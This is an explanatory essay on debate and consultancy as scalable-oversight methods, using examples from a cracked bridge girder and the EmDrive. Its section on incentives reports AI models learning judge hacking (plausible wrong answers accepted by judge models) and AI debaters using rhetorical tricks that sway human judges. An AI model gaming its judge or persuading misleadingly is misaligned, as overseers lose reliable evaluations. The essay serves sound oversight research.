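# Debate as a way for non-experts to judge disputed technical claims

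## The non-expert's problem and the idea of debate

Two qualified people sometimes give contradictory answers to the same technical question, and someone without their training has to choose between them. For example, two engineers may disagree about why a bridge girder cracked, and a juror or town council that can't redo the analysis must decide which of them to believe. Debate is a procedure for such cases. Two parties argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less about the subject than either of them decides between them. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors do, and most later work on it has had the same purpose. The debaters don't have to be AI systems, though, and in several experiments they were people.

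The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called the judge's predicament the "novice/2-experts problem". He found an early form of it in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a person pretending to be one. Goldman's novice either has no opinions in the field or does not trust them enough to measure the experts against them. A physicist can compare a colleague's statements with what she already knows, and the novice can't. Goldman also assumed that lack of time, money or ability keeps the novice from becoming an expert before the decision falls due. A juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree has an easier way out, since the juror can ask whether each witness was really there and how well each of them sees. Goldman looked for similar checks on experts and listed five kinds of evidence:

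- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts with one side or the other;
- appraisals of the two by "meta-experts", people in a position to rate them, including degrees and other credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' track records.

Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes: a thousand of them add nothing to the guru's own word. The point has an exact form. Let $H$ be the disputed hypothesis, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two experts believe it. Learning both facts should multiply the novice's odds on $H$ by

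$$\frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

If the second expert is as likely to follow the first when the first is wrong as when the first is right, the right-hand fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds no evidence. So the novice has to know something about how the experts came to agree. Credentials have the same weakness, because the people who award them mostly certify that a candidate shares the field's methods and basic beliefs.

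Interests are often easier to find out about. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. He thought track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may be one that anybody can assess later. For example, an ordinary person in 2000 could not say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right has shown their expertise to non-experts. However, a juror cannot collect the witnesses' past predictions during a trial, and philosophers still dispute how far a novice can apply any of these criteria without some expertise.

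Agreement, credentials, interests and track records are evidence about the engineers, while the arguments are about the girder itself and are the hardest evidence for a novice to use. Goldman divided the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, whose truth the novice has no way of knowing, and exoteric ones, which the novice can check. Most of the premises that matter are esoteric. The novice will also find it hard to judge how strongly the premises support the conclusion, which is often what the experts disagree about.

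Goldman therefore distinguished two ways a novice can learn from an argument. The novice can learn directly, by seeing that the premises are true and support the conclusion, or indirectly, by inferring from how the experts argue which of them knows more. Suppose one engineer answers every point the other raises, while the other leaves several points unanswered. Even if the novice cannot tell whether the answers are any good, greater expertise would explain the difference, and it makes a correct conclusion more likely. But practice at arguing would explain the difference too. Goldman was especially wary of quickness and smoothness, which a well-coached witness can display without knowing much.

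### The debate game

The designers of debate wanted rules under which a judge could get more out of the arguments. In Goldman's terms, the hope is to drive a dispute about esoteric matters down to an exoteric statement, which the judge can then assess directly. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described the simplest version as a game with five parts:

1. Both debaters see a question.
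2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One side's win is the other side's loss, so each debater tries only to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge follows a simple instruction, such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing. The running example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer, so the judge leans towards Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure, since the judge felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports. The debaters do not list everything relevant to the choice.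 If Alice had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, she would have lost, because Bob's answer had beaten her original one.

In the original proposal, the game is a training method. Two copies of an AI model play it against each other many times, learn from the verdicts, and afterwards answer questions without debating. A council with a cracked girder wants a correct verdict from a single debate. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI, pointed out this difference in an interview with Daniel Filan. She said that one win is evidence for the winner's answer only if the loser played well and raised the criticisms that mattered. The judge may check the last statement directly, but still has to rely on Goldman's indirect inference, trusting that a competent opponent attacked the weakest part of the case.

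Debate depends on the premise that, in the words of Irving and colleagues, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrated it with a game in which two people see a photograph and the judge does not. Alice truthfully says that it shows a cat and that a small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says the green is a blade of grass. Alice answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, so Bob needs another lie. Each lie has to fit facts that the liar did not choose, and the honest debater needs to find only one that it doesn't fit. In informal play the honest side usually won. But Irving and colleagues did not assume that the premise always holds. It has to be tested for each kind of question and judge, and where it fails, the better liar has the advantage.

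### One path through the tree

The theoretical case for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a deliberately limited algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, this judge can solve the problems in the class called P. If a single adviser can give it one statement, it can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions may be very hard to find but are easy to check. Drawing up a school timetable without clashes is one example.

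With two debaters, the judge can settle harder questions. Suppose Alice makes a statement $x$ and Bob a reply $y$. Alice's answer stands if she has some $x$ that convinces the judge whatever $y$ Bob chooses, or in symbols $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)=1$, where $q$ is the question and $H$ the judge. Each further exchange adds another $\exists$ ("there is a statement") and $\forall$ ("for every reply") to the formula. If the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question and both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

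All the statements and replies that the debaters could make form a tree, which branches at every turn and soon becomes too large for anyone to read. Even a weak judge may be able to assess a debate, because it follows only one path down the tree. Irving and colleagues compared this with Go, where the best opening move depends on an astronomical number of continuations, but a beginner who knows the scoring rules can see who won a particular game. If both players were strong, the result is evidence about the opening.

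Their example of counting prime numbers shows how one path can be enough. In a small version, Alice says there are 26 primes below 100, when there are actually 25. She must also say how many are below 50, and she correctly says 15, which commits her to 11 in the upper half. Bob knows there are only 10 there, so he points to that half. Alice splits it again, Bob again points to the part with the false count, and this continues until Alice is claiming that a single number, such as 91, is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7 and gets 13. The judge only had to add, subtract and test one number, without counting any primes. Because each round halves the range, even a range of $2^{100}$ numbers (more than $10^{30}$) takes only about a hundred rounds.

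Two people who disagree about a long physical simulation can use the same method. One gives the state at the end and at the midpoint, the other indicates which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until they disagree about a single step. Irving and colleagues noted that this works only for deterministic simulations. If every step includes random noise, a dishonest debater can pick noise that looks plausible at each step and still arrive at a very improbable result.

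Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) later strengthened the mathematics in *Debate is efficient with your time*, which studies how much of a debate the judge has to read. In their construction, one debater writes out every intermediate result of a computation, and the other either accepts it or points to one step that does not follow. The judge reads which step the opponent picked, then checks that step and its two inputs. For a computation with $s$ steps, the judge reads about $\log_2 s + 3$ bits, or about 23 bits for a million steps. They proved that reading a logarithmic number of bits is enough to judge anything that efficient debate can decide.

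The complexity results may not apply to a case like the council's girder, and Irving and colleagues called them "analogies only". The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake. In the prime-counting example, Bob has to know which half contains the false count, but an honest human expert may sense that a conclusion is wrong without knowing where the error is.

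Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, raised a different objection, that a debater may be unable to find a winning strategy even when one exists. They expect an advanced AI system's main advantage over people to come from having learned facts about the world that people have not, rather than from raw computation. This seems right about human experts too. An engineer knows how steel behaves, and repeatedly halving a dispute does not reduce that knowledge to arithmetic. They also proved that wrong verdicts, some of which lay judges will certainly give, can do disproportionate damage when debaters learn from them. For any constant $d$ above 1, there are problems where the best learner makes at most $d$ mistakes if every verdict is correct, but where $k$ wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes at least proportional to $d$ times $k$.

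In the first experiment, Irving and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from a few randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two programs saw the whole image. One committed to the correct digit and the other to a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. They could choose misleading pixels but could not misreport them. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% with six pixels from a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. When the dishonest program did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest one won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The result was the first sign that a judge can gain from evidence when a liar picks half of it, but the task was very far from a technical dispute because it involved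 no language and no reasoning that a judge might fail to follow.

### Amplification

The MNIST judge is a simple case of amplification, in which a limited judge reaches correct answers beyond its unaided ability, with help whose parts it can check. The term comes from iterated amplification, a related proposal that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018). In this proposal, a person splits a question that is too hard to answer directly into subquestions. Copies of an AI model answer the subquestions, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined result, which makes it a slightly better assistant for the next round. In Barnes's version of the holiday question, the subquestions would be which climates the traveller likes, what the flights cost, and whether the passport is ready.

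Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned them almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks this way.

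Iterated amplification and debate both use a tree of subquestions. In iterated amplification, independent copies of the model answer the subquestions throughout the tree and pass their answers upwards. In debate, the opponents choose one branch and follow it to the bottom, and each has a side to defend. Debaters are therefore less impartial, but debate has an advantage for a judge without training. Irving and colleagues pointed out that it can work even when no human could think of the right subquestions. A council member who knows nothing about metal fatigue would not know what to ask about the girder, but the opposing engineer would, and has every reason to ask it.

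Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, suggested that debate amplifies a judge's existing strengths and weaknesses. A judge who can follow an argument and will give up a mistaken belief would get better answers than they could reach alone, while one who welcomes anything that confirms their prejudices would get debaters who have learned to appeal to those prejudices. If so, there is a threshold of ability above which debate helps and below which it does harm. They presented this threshold as an intuition, and added that it might vary so much between questions that even quite strong judges would fall below it on many of them.

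### Consultancy, and what the judge lacks

To test whether debate helps, experimenters usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question them. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time and doubled the adviser's text allowance so that a round contained as much argument as one with two debaters. Any difference between the two methods is therefore mostly the effect of having an opponent.

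Consultancy was meant as a worst case of a common way of training AI models, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. Everyday use of AI is similar. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person who questions one model and then decides whether to accept its answer is in a consultancy. The same could be said of a client with a single engineer.

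Even so, Kenton and colleagues (2024) argued in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that consultancy is probably a weak baseline for debate, because an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time is worse than most real advisers. They also tried "open consultancy", in which the adviser, an AI model, picks the answer it will defend. Their AI judges found the adviser equally convincing whether it had picked the right answer or the wrong one. A judge may therefore do fairly well on average with a single adviser who is usually right, but still get no warning when the advice is bad.

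The experiments also differ in what the judge lacks. The judge faces an information gap when the debaters have seen a text or data that the judge has not, and an expertise gap when the judge sees the same material but lacks the training to understand it. If the council has not seen the photographs of the girder, a debater can close the gap by producing the right one. But more photographs will not help a council that already has them and cannot tell a fatigue crack from damage caused by a single overload. Someone has to connect the marks on the steel to something the council can check.

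Experimenters have mostly studied information gaps, because they are easy to create. In the MNIST game, the judge could not see the image. OpenAI (2018) acknowledged in its web announcement of *AI safety via debate* that the experiment used debaters with knowledge the judge lacked, although the eventual aim was debaters with capabilities the judge lacks. Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read, and let the debaters reveal short passages that the software marked as verbatim. Any literate adult could have answered the questions after reading the story. They called this an "expertise gap", but conceded that it was a limited one and that the results might not carry over to differences in reasoning skill or to larger gaps in knowledge.

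In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) made a related distinction between debates where the judge lacks a text that the debaters have and debates where the judge is a weaker AI model than the debaters. A weaker model is a closer stand-in for an untrained person, but still a rough one, because a layperson may be as intelligent as the expert and never have studied the subject. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) holds that in a good test, the debaters should be ahead of the judge in several respects at once, including logical reasoning and factual knowledge.

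A verbatim quotation can settle a dispute about what happens in a story, but it helps much less when the judge cannot interpret it. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science in which the debaters could point to definitions on Wikipedia. The judge, a layperson, misunderstood the question and decided for the dishonest debater, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding.

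## Choosing and wording a question that debate can settle

Before the debate starts, the judge has to decide whether argument can settle the dispute. Two engineers arguing about a cracked girder may disagree about a calculation, a measurement, a forecast or a price, and debate helps with some of these much more than with others.

### Four kinds of technical disagreement

Sometimes experts disagree about what follows from principles they both accept. Suppose both engineers accept the girder's dimensions, the traffic load and the strength of the steel, but one calculates a stress twice as high as the other. At least one of them has made a mistake in the working. Debate suits this kind of dispute best, because the engineers can narrow it to one line of the working, as Alice and Bob did with the primes. Debate is a way of checking step-by-step reasoning. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and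 Christiano distinguished knowledge that people reach by such reasoning from knowledge that they get by generalising from data.

Experts may also disagree about a measurement. For example, one engineer relies on a strain gauge reading that showed a girder bending too far, and the other says the gauge was faulty. A debate can bring out how the technician calibrated the gauge and whether a second gauge agreed with it. These facts may be enough to show that the reading doesn't support the conclusion. But if nobody took the reading that would decide the matter, the debaters cannot supply it.

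A dispute about whether an untested design, such as a new kind of repair plate, will work is partly about calculations and partly about the future. Debaters can check the calculations, bring up similar designs that failed, and press each other to name a test result that would change their minds. The judge will usually end up with a better estimate of the odds and a better idea of what to test, but still won't know whether the plate will hold.

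Finally, the engineers may agree that the girder has a one in ten thousand chance of failing each year but disagree about whether that is acceptable. Debate can establish what each option would cost and how much risk it would remove. The council has to decide how much risk the town should accept, and an engineering degree gives neither debater special authority on that question.

Most real disputes combine several questions. Whether to close a cracked bridge, for example, depends on the stress in the girder, the length of the crack, the prospects of repair and the value of keeping the road open. If the judge puts these to debate as one question, a debater who is losing on the stress calculation can start talking about the cost of a diversion. It is better to separate the questions and debate only those that argument can settle.

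### What makes a good question

Experimenters have had to think about this carefully, because a badly chosen question can make a debate fail for reasons that have nothing to do with debate. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), described how they looked for suitable questions. They tried questions about texts that only the debaters could read in full, but settled on *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. They wanted concepts that were unfamiliar and confusing to the judge, so that there would be an expertise gap. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in water, and the reader has to say whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. (It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water.)

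They wanted a question to have six properties:

1. Smart, attentive judges often get it wrong, while the debaters reliably get it right. Otherwise the experimenters can't tell whether debate helped.
2. The experimenters understand the problem fairly well, so that they can follow which claims are correct and how the parts of an argument support each other. This conflicts somewhat with the first property, but experimenters can spend time studying the answer.
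3. No simple argument settles it at once. The experimenters were more interested in problems where the judge has to put several strands of reasoning together.
4. It needs little formal mathematics. They were already fairly confident that debate would work for mathematics, and wanted to study less exact reasoning.
5. The debaters know the answer because they understand the problem, and not only because they have seen what happens.
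6. Anyone who understands the problem will agree that one answer is right.

A council responsible for a bridge can ignore some of these properties. A simple argument that settled the matter would be welcome, and the council has no experimenter who already understands the problem. But it does need debaters who can reliably find the answer, because if both engineers are guessing, the debate will only show which of them is more persuasive. The last two properties matter to every judge, and Barnes and colleagues learned about both from questions that went wrong.

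One of these was about slinkies, the toy springs, which can behave in ways that most people don't expect. Videos showed definitively what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could find a convincing explanation. An honest debater could only have described the behavior and pointed to the videos. Since the videos are better evidence than most arguments, it makes sense to show them to the judge and skip the debate. Without them, a dishonest debater with a plausible story about springs would probably have done better than an honest one with no explanation. Experts are often in this position, since much of what they know rests on experience that they can't turn into an argument.

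Other questions looked promising until someone tried to argue for the wrong answer. The team then realised that the question left something unspecified, and that the "wrong" answer was right on another reasonable reading. They hoped they could often fix this by changing the set-up in the question. A judge can use the same check before a real debate by having someone sketch the best case for each answer. If one case depends on an unusual reading of the question, the wording needs more work.

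### From a vague claim to two definite answers

A typical dispute starts with a claim like "The girder was badly designed", which two engineers could argue about for days without contradicting each other. One may mean that the designer broke the rules of the time, and the other that a modern designer would do better. The judge has to replace "badly" with something the debaters can calculate or look up. For example, the judge could ask whether the stress at the weld, under the traffic load in the original specification, exceeded the limit in the design code in force when the girder was designed. The engineers would then contradict each other if one answered yes and the other no.

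Two answers that sound like opposites may not exclude each other. "Fatigue or overload?" is a poor question to ask about a crack, because a crack can grow slowly for years until a single heavy lorry makes it much worse. Both answers can also be false, if the crack began as a flaw in the casting. That would be a serious problem under the rules of Barnes and colleagues, who told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest. A safer question is whether any part of the crack was there before the lorry crossed, since the answer has to be yes or no.

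Even yes-or-no questions can fail if they assume something false. Barnes and Christiano gave the old philosophical example "The King of France is bald", which is awkward to call true or false because France has no king. They solved this by having debaters argue about which of two answers to a question was better, rather than whether a claim was true.

Debaters may find an ambiguity in a question even if the judge has worded it carefully. Barnes and Christiano therefore added a "question-definer", a person whom the debaters could ask what the wording meant and whose rulings were final. The question-definer did not see the debate or know the answer, but could read other problems from the same book to see which simplifications its author usually made, such as ignoring friction. They were also supposed to know no more physics than the judge, which presumably made their rulings less likely to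 hint at the answer.

A council could give this job to its clerk, who would know what the council needs to decide but would have no book of similar problems to consult. If an engineer asks whether "safe" means safe for cars or for forty-tonne lorries, the answer depends on which vehicles the council plans to let across.

The question-definer rules only on the original question, but the debaters introduce new words as they argue. In a version of the ice problem with an iceberg in a full tub, one debater said that as the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. "The iceberg" could mean only the remaining ice, whose displacement does increase, or the ice and air together, whose displacement stays the same. Only the total displacement determines whether the water spills. The debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent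 attacked. Barnes and colleagues later used rules of structured debate, including cross-examination, to make debaters commit to one meaning. A judge can prevent some of this ambiguity by having both sides agree on definitions of the main terms before they start.

### A worked example: the EmDrive

The EmDrive is a closed metal cavity shaped like a cone with its tip cut off. A transmitter fills it with microwaves, and its supporters say this pushes the device along, although nothing leaves it. Roger Shawyer, a British engineer, designed it, and the magazine *New Scientist* made it widely known in 2006. A spacecraft with such an engine would need electricity but not the heavy propellant that rockets have to carry.

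The best-known evidence for it came from Eagleworks, a small NASA laboratory. *Measurement of Impulsive Thrust from a Closed Radio Frequency Cavity in Vacuum* (2016), by White, March and colleagues, reported a thrust of 1.2 ± 0.1 millinewtons per kilowatt. They ran the device at 40, 60 and 80 watts and reported forces of 30 to 128 micronewtons. A hundred micronewtons is roughly the weight of ten milligrams. For comparison, a photon rocket is a lamp or laser shining backwards, which recoils because light carries a little momentum. It produces only about 3.3 micronewtons per kilowatt. The reported thrust per kilowatt was about 360 times as large.

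"Does the EmDrive work?" is no better as a question than "Was the girder badly designed?" Someone might answer yes because the balance moved, because a new force moved it, or because the device could drive a spacecraft. At least three definite questions are hidden in it, and each has a yes and a no:

- If the standard laws of mechanics and electromagnetism hold, can microwaves inside a closed cavity push it along?
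- Did the 2016 tests rule out heat as the cause of the force they recorded?
- With heat and other known disturbances removed, does the device produce more thrust per kilowatt than a photon rocket?

Whether the standard laws of physics allow the EmDrive to work depends on what follows from agreed principles, and a lay judge can follow the argument. Egan's *Resonant Modes of a Conical Cavity* gives it in a few lines. Momentum is conserved, so a spacecraft can gain momentum in one direction only if something else gains as much in the other. The EmDrive emits nothing, and *NASA's 'Impossible' Space Engine Tested* (Drake, 2018) compares it to a pilot trying to fly a spacecraft by hitting his head on the dashboard. Shawyer claimed that the microwaves inside carry the opposite momentum, but when the engine is switched off, the walls absorb the microwaves, leaving nothing to balance the change in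 the spacecraft's momentum.

The usual reply, that the microwaves push harder on the wide end than on the narrow one, leaves out the force on the side walls. Egan calculated that in a simplified cavity, the microwaves exert a net force on the two ends of between 9 and 10 newtons towards the wide end for every joule of microwave energy inside. Because the side walls slope, the microwaves also push on them with an exactly equal force in the opposite direction. A judge can see that the reply omits this force without following the Bessel functions in the calculation.

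Higgins (2015), in *Reconciling a Reactionless Propulsive Drive with the First Law of Thermodynamics*, made a separate argument from energy. Suppose a device gives a constant thrust of $\eta$ newtons for each watt. If it runs at power $P$ for a time $t$ and pushes a mass $m$ from rest, the mass reaches the speed $v = \eta P t/m$. The energy supplied is therefore $Pt = mv/\eta$, while the kinetic energy of the mass is $\tfrac{1}{2}mv^2$. Doubling the speed takes twice the energy but gives four times the kinetic energy. Above the speed

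$$v = \frac{2}{\eta}$$

the mass has more energy than anyone put in. Someone could slow it down with a generator, feed part of the energy back and keep the rest, which would make the device a perpetual motion machine.

For the thrust reported in 2016, this speed is about 1,670 kilometres per second, which is far beyond any spacecraft but only about 0.6% of the speed of light. Some earlier reports claimed up to 0.4 newtons per kilowatt, which would lower the speed to 5 kilometres per second. The formula needs a correction from relativity at speeds close to that of light. With that correction, Higgins showed that a photon rocket never gains more kinetic energy than the energy supplied to it, but anything with more thrust per kilowatt does so at some speed below that of light. An ordinary rocket also conserves energy when the energy of the propellant it throws out is counted.

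A supporter who can't find a mistake in these steps has to reject one of the starting points. White and colleagues suggested that the cavity pushes against the "quantum vacuum", the fluctuating fields that physicists find even in empty space, and leaves a wake in it as a boat does in water. Ten years later, Pinheiro (2026), in *Nonlinear Scalar Interactions in the EMDrive*, added a new field to the standard theory of electromagnetism and derived a possible thrust from it. A lay judge can't assess either theory but doesn't need to, because the question began with "if the standard laws hold". A supporter who brings in new physics has given up the argument that the device works under those laws.

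The remaining question is whether established physics is wrong, and the record is strong evidence that it isn't. *In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust* (2021) says that almost every test of physics is also a test of the conservation of momentum. A judge could reasonably have bet against the EmDrive on this ground alone. But a supporter could answer that a sound measurement outranks any theory, so the dispute became one about measurement error.

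White and colleagues had mounted the device on a torsion pendulum, a balance whose arm swings when something pushes it. They knew that heat also moved the arm, because a metal heat sink expanded and shifted the device's centre of gravity. In both the forward and reverse tests, the heat moved the arm in the same direction as thrust would. To separate the two effects, they fitted a straight line to part of the rising displacement curve and slid it down until it met the point where the power came on. In one run at 60 watts, the line moved 3.77 micrometres, which they converted into 106 micronewtons of thrust.

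Hathaway (2017), in *Close Look at Recent EmDrive Paper*, objected that this procedure assumes what it should prove. Hathaway, an electrical engineer whose laboratory tests unusual propulsion devices, pointed out that nobody had shown that the curve consisted of one thrust and one heat effect. White and colleagues could have tested a dummy of the same shape and weight, with a resistor or light bulb inside to heat it, but they had not. He also noticed that the forces differed with the direction of the device and did not rise steadily with power. A judge without any physics can check this against the averages of the reported runs:

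| Power | Average force, forward | Average force, reversed | Force expected at 1.2 mN/kW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 W | 44 µN | 33 µN | 48 µN |
| 60 W | 108 µN | 64 µN | 72 µN |
| 80 W | 104 µN | 71 µN | 96 µN |

The stated uncertainty was only 6 micronewtons per run, so the gap between forward and reversed thrust at 60 watts needs an explanation. White and colleagues had a case against heat. They argued that heat should produce a smooth curve, while theirs had a sudden change of slope, and that this change disappeared when they pointed the device along the arm so that it could not turn the arm. But they conceded that they had dealt with thermal shift only "to a degree", and recommended a different kind of balance that would be immune to it. A debate about whether the 2016 tests ruled out heat could therefore have ended with the judge reading that passage and answering no.

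That answer doesn't show that heat caused the reading, and finding out would take further tests. Critics of the EmDrive disagreed about whether those tests were worth paying for. Hathaway wanted more tests with better controls, while Higgins thought the long history of failed perpetual motion machines should discourage further investment.

Martin Tajmar's group at the Dresden University of Technology ran more tests in 2018. Drake reported that when they cut the power reaching the cavity until it contained essentially no microwaves, the "thrust" was still there. They suspected that the current in the power cables was interacting with the Earth's magnetic field, and *Team tests feasibility of EmDrive and Mach Effect Thrusters* (2018) reported their warning that poorly shielded cables were a major source of false signals. Other experts agreed, although one of them, Jim Woodward, objected that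 the power had been too low to show a real effect.

If a debate had taken place at that point, an honest debater who followed the best expert opinion might well have told the judge that magnetism explained the NASA result. The supporter could have found a good reply in the 2016 paper. The cables had run the same way in every orientation, so a magnetic force would have pushed the arm in the same direction each time, but the arm had not always moved in the same direction. The judge could reasonably have given the supporter that point, and perhaps the debate.

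By 2021 the Dresden group had a different explanation. They rebuilt the NASA configuration and got a similar apparent thrust, but it vanished when they hung the engine from a single point. In Tajmar's account (*In a comprehensive new test, the EmDrive fails to generate any thrust*), heat from the engine had warped the parts that fixed it to the balance, which shifted the zero point. *High-Accuracy Thrust Measurements of the EMDrive and Elimination of False-Positive Effects* (2021) describes the improved balance, on which a battery pack powered the device so that no outside cables could disturb it. The group found no thrust over a wide band of frequencies. Any undetected thrust had to be smaller than that of a photon rocket of the same power, which ruled out the earlier results by a factor of at least a hundred. Critics objected to these tests too, so the group changed its set-ups and tried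 again. *Thrust Measurements of Microwave-, Superconducting- and Laser-Type EMDrives* (2022) reports still no net thrust above the noise of the balance.

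## Choosing the debaters and what they are rewarded for

Once the council has a well-worded question about its girder, it can hire one engineer or two to argue it, assign their sides or let them choose, and pay them for winning, for agreeing or for their time. Most of the evidence about these choices comes from experiments with AI models, because researchers can reward a model thousands of times and see what it learns to do.

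### Paying for what looks right

Suppose the council hires a single engineer and pays her a bonus if the councillors find her report convincing. She can earn it by working out why the girder cracked, or by writing something that sounds right to people who can't check it. Let $a$ be the share of her answers that are correct, $t$ the chance that the council accepts a correct answer, and $f$ the chance that it accepts a wrong one. Her chance of a bonus is

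$$a\,t + (1-a)\,f$$

With $a = 0.6$, $t = 0.8$ and $f = 0.6$, this comes to 72%. Raising her accuracy by ten percentage points brings it to 74%, while making her wrong answers ten points more likely to convince brings it to 76%. The benefit of greater accuracy is proportional to $t - f$, so it shrinks as her errors become more plausible. A council that keeps rehiring the engineers it finds most convincing will therefore select for plausible errors, even if the engineers all believe what they write.

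Training an AI model on a judge's ratings is like this rehiring. It rewards judge hacking, winning approval by exploiting weaknesses in the judge's judgement rather than by being right.

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school arithmetic problems without an opponent. A judge model, which saw each solution but not the correct answer, set the reward. Across 12 pairings of model and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than four points, although the judge accepted increasingly many answers in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded this. In one pairing, acceptance rose from 57% to 91% while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. In another, the judge ended up accepting nearly every answer from a model that was right 2% of the time. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger model gained 5.4 points. The smaller one made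 no clear gain even then, so the judge may not be what limited its accuracy.

One of the accepted answers was about three children who had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. Every step was correct except the total, which the model gave as 31 instead of 41. The judge in this case, the strongest in its family of models, was harder to fool than the smaller ones, but late in training it still accepted about half of the wrong answers.

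### What an opponent changes

An opponent rewarded for finding the mistake would have pointed to that total, and almost any judge can add 5, 8 and 28. In the formula, a good opponent lowers $f$, so being right is again the better strategy. This only works for errors that the opponent can find and the judge can recognise once someone points them out, and the incentive to make other errors is unchanged.

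The opponent also wins by convincing the judge, so it has the same temptation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people each read one debate in which two AI models accused different suspects in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: anchoring the reader on an early claim, padding the argument, reasoning fallaciously or using needless jargon. That side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent person in others. On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Only 30% of participants could say afterwards which side had used a trick. Of those who could, 48% had voted for that side, compared with 63% of those who couldn't.

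Liu and colleagues kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one of six AI judges, so average rhetoric would probably have less effect, though a debater who had trained against human judges might have more. Participants who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. They may just have been more careful readers, but a judge could copy them with little effort.

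### Who argues, and for which side

Human judges seem to benefit more from two advisers than from one. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate but didn't improve after they questioned a single adviser.

With two advisers, however, one may be better at arguing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, had four AI models debate 145 moral questions and matters of opinion. In one format, each model argued both sides of every question against each of the others. OpenAI's o3 won more than 70% of its debates, and having the better side can't explain this, since it defended both. A council would have the same problem if only one of its engineers regularly testified in court. To avoid this, it can look for engineers with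 similar experience and give them the same time and money to prepare. Two copies of one AI model are equally able, but they probably share blind spots, so one may be unable to spot the other's errors.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helped AI judges only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims.

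Experimenters usually assign the sides, which guarantees that the wrong answer has a defender. But as Carro and colleagues point out, a debater assigned the wrong answer may sincerely believe it, and can then argue for it as well as the opponent argues for the truth. The debater assigned the right answer may also think it is wrong. Two engineers who already disagree have chosen their own sides, so neither is assigned a position they don't believe, but they can pick the side they expect the judge to favor.

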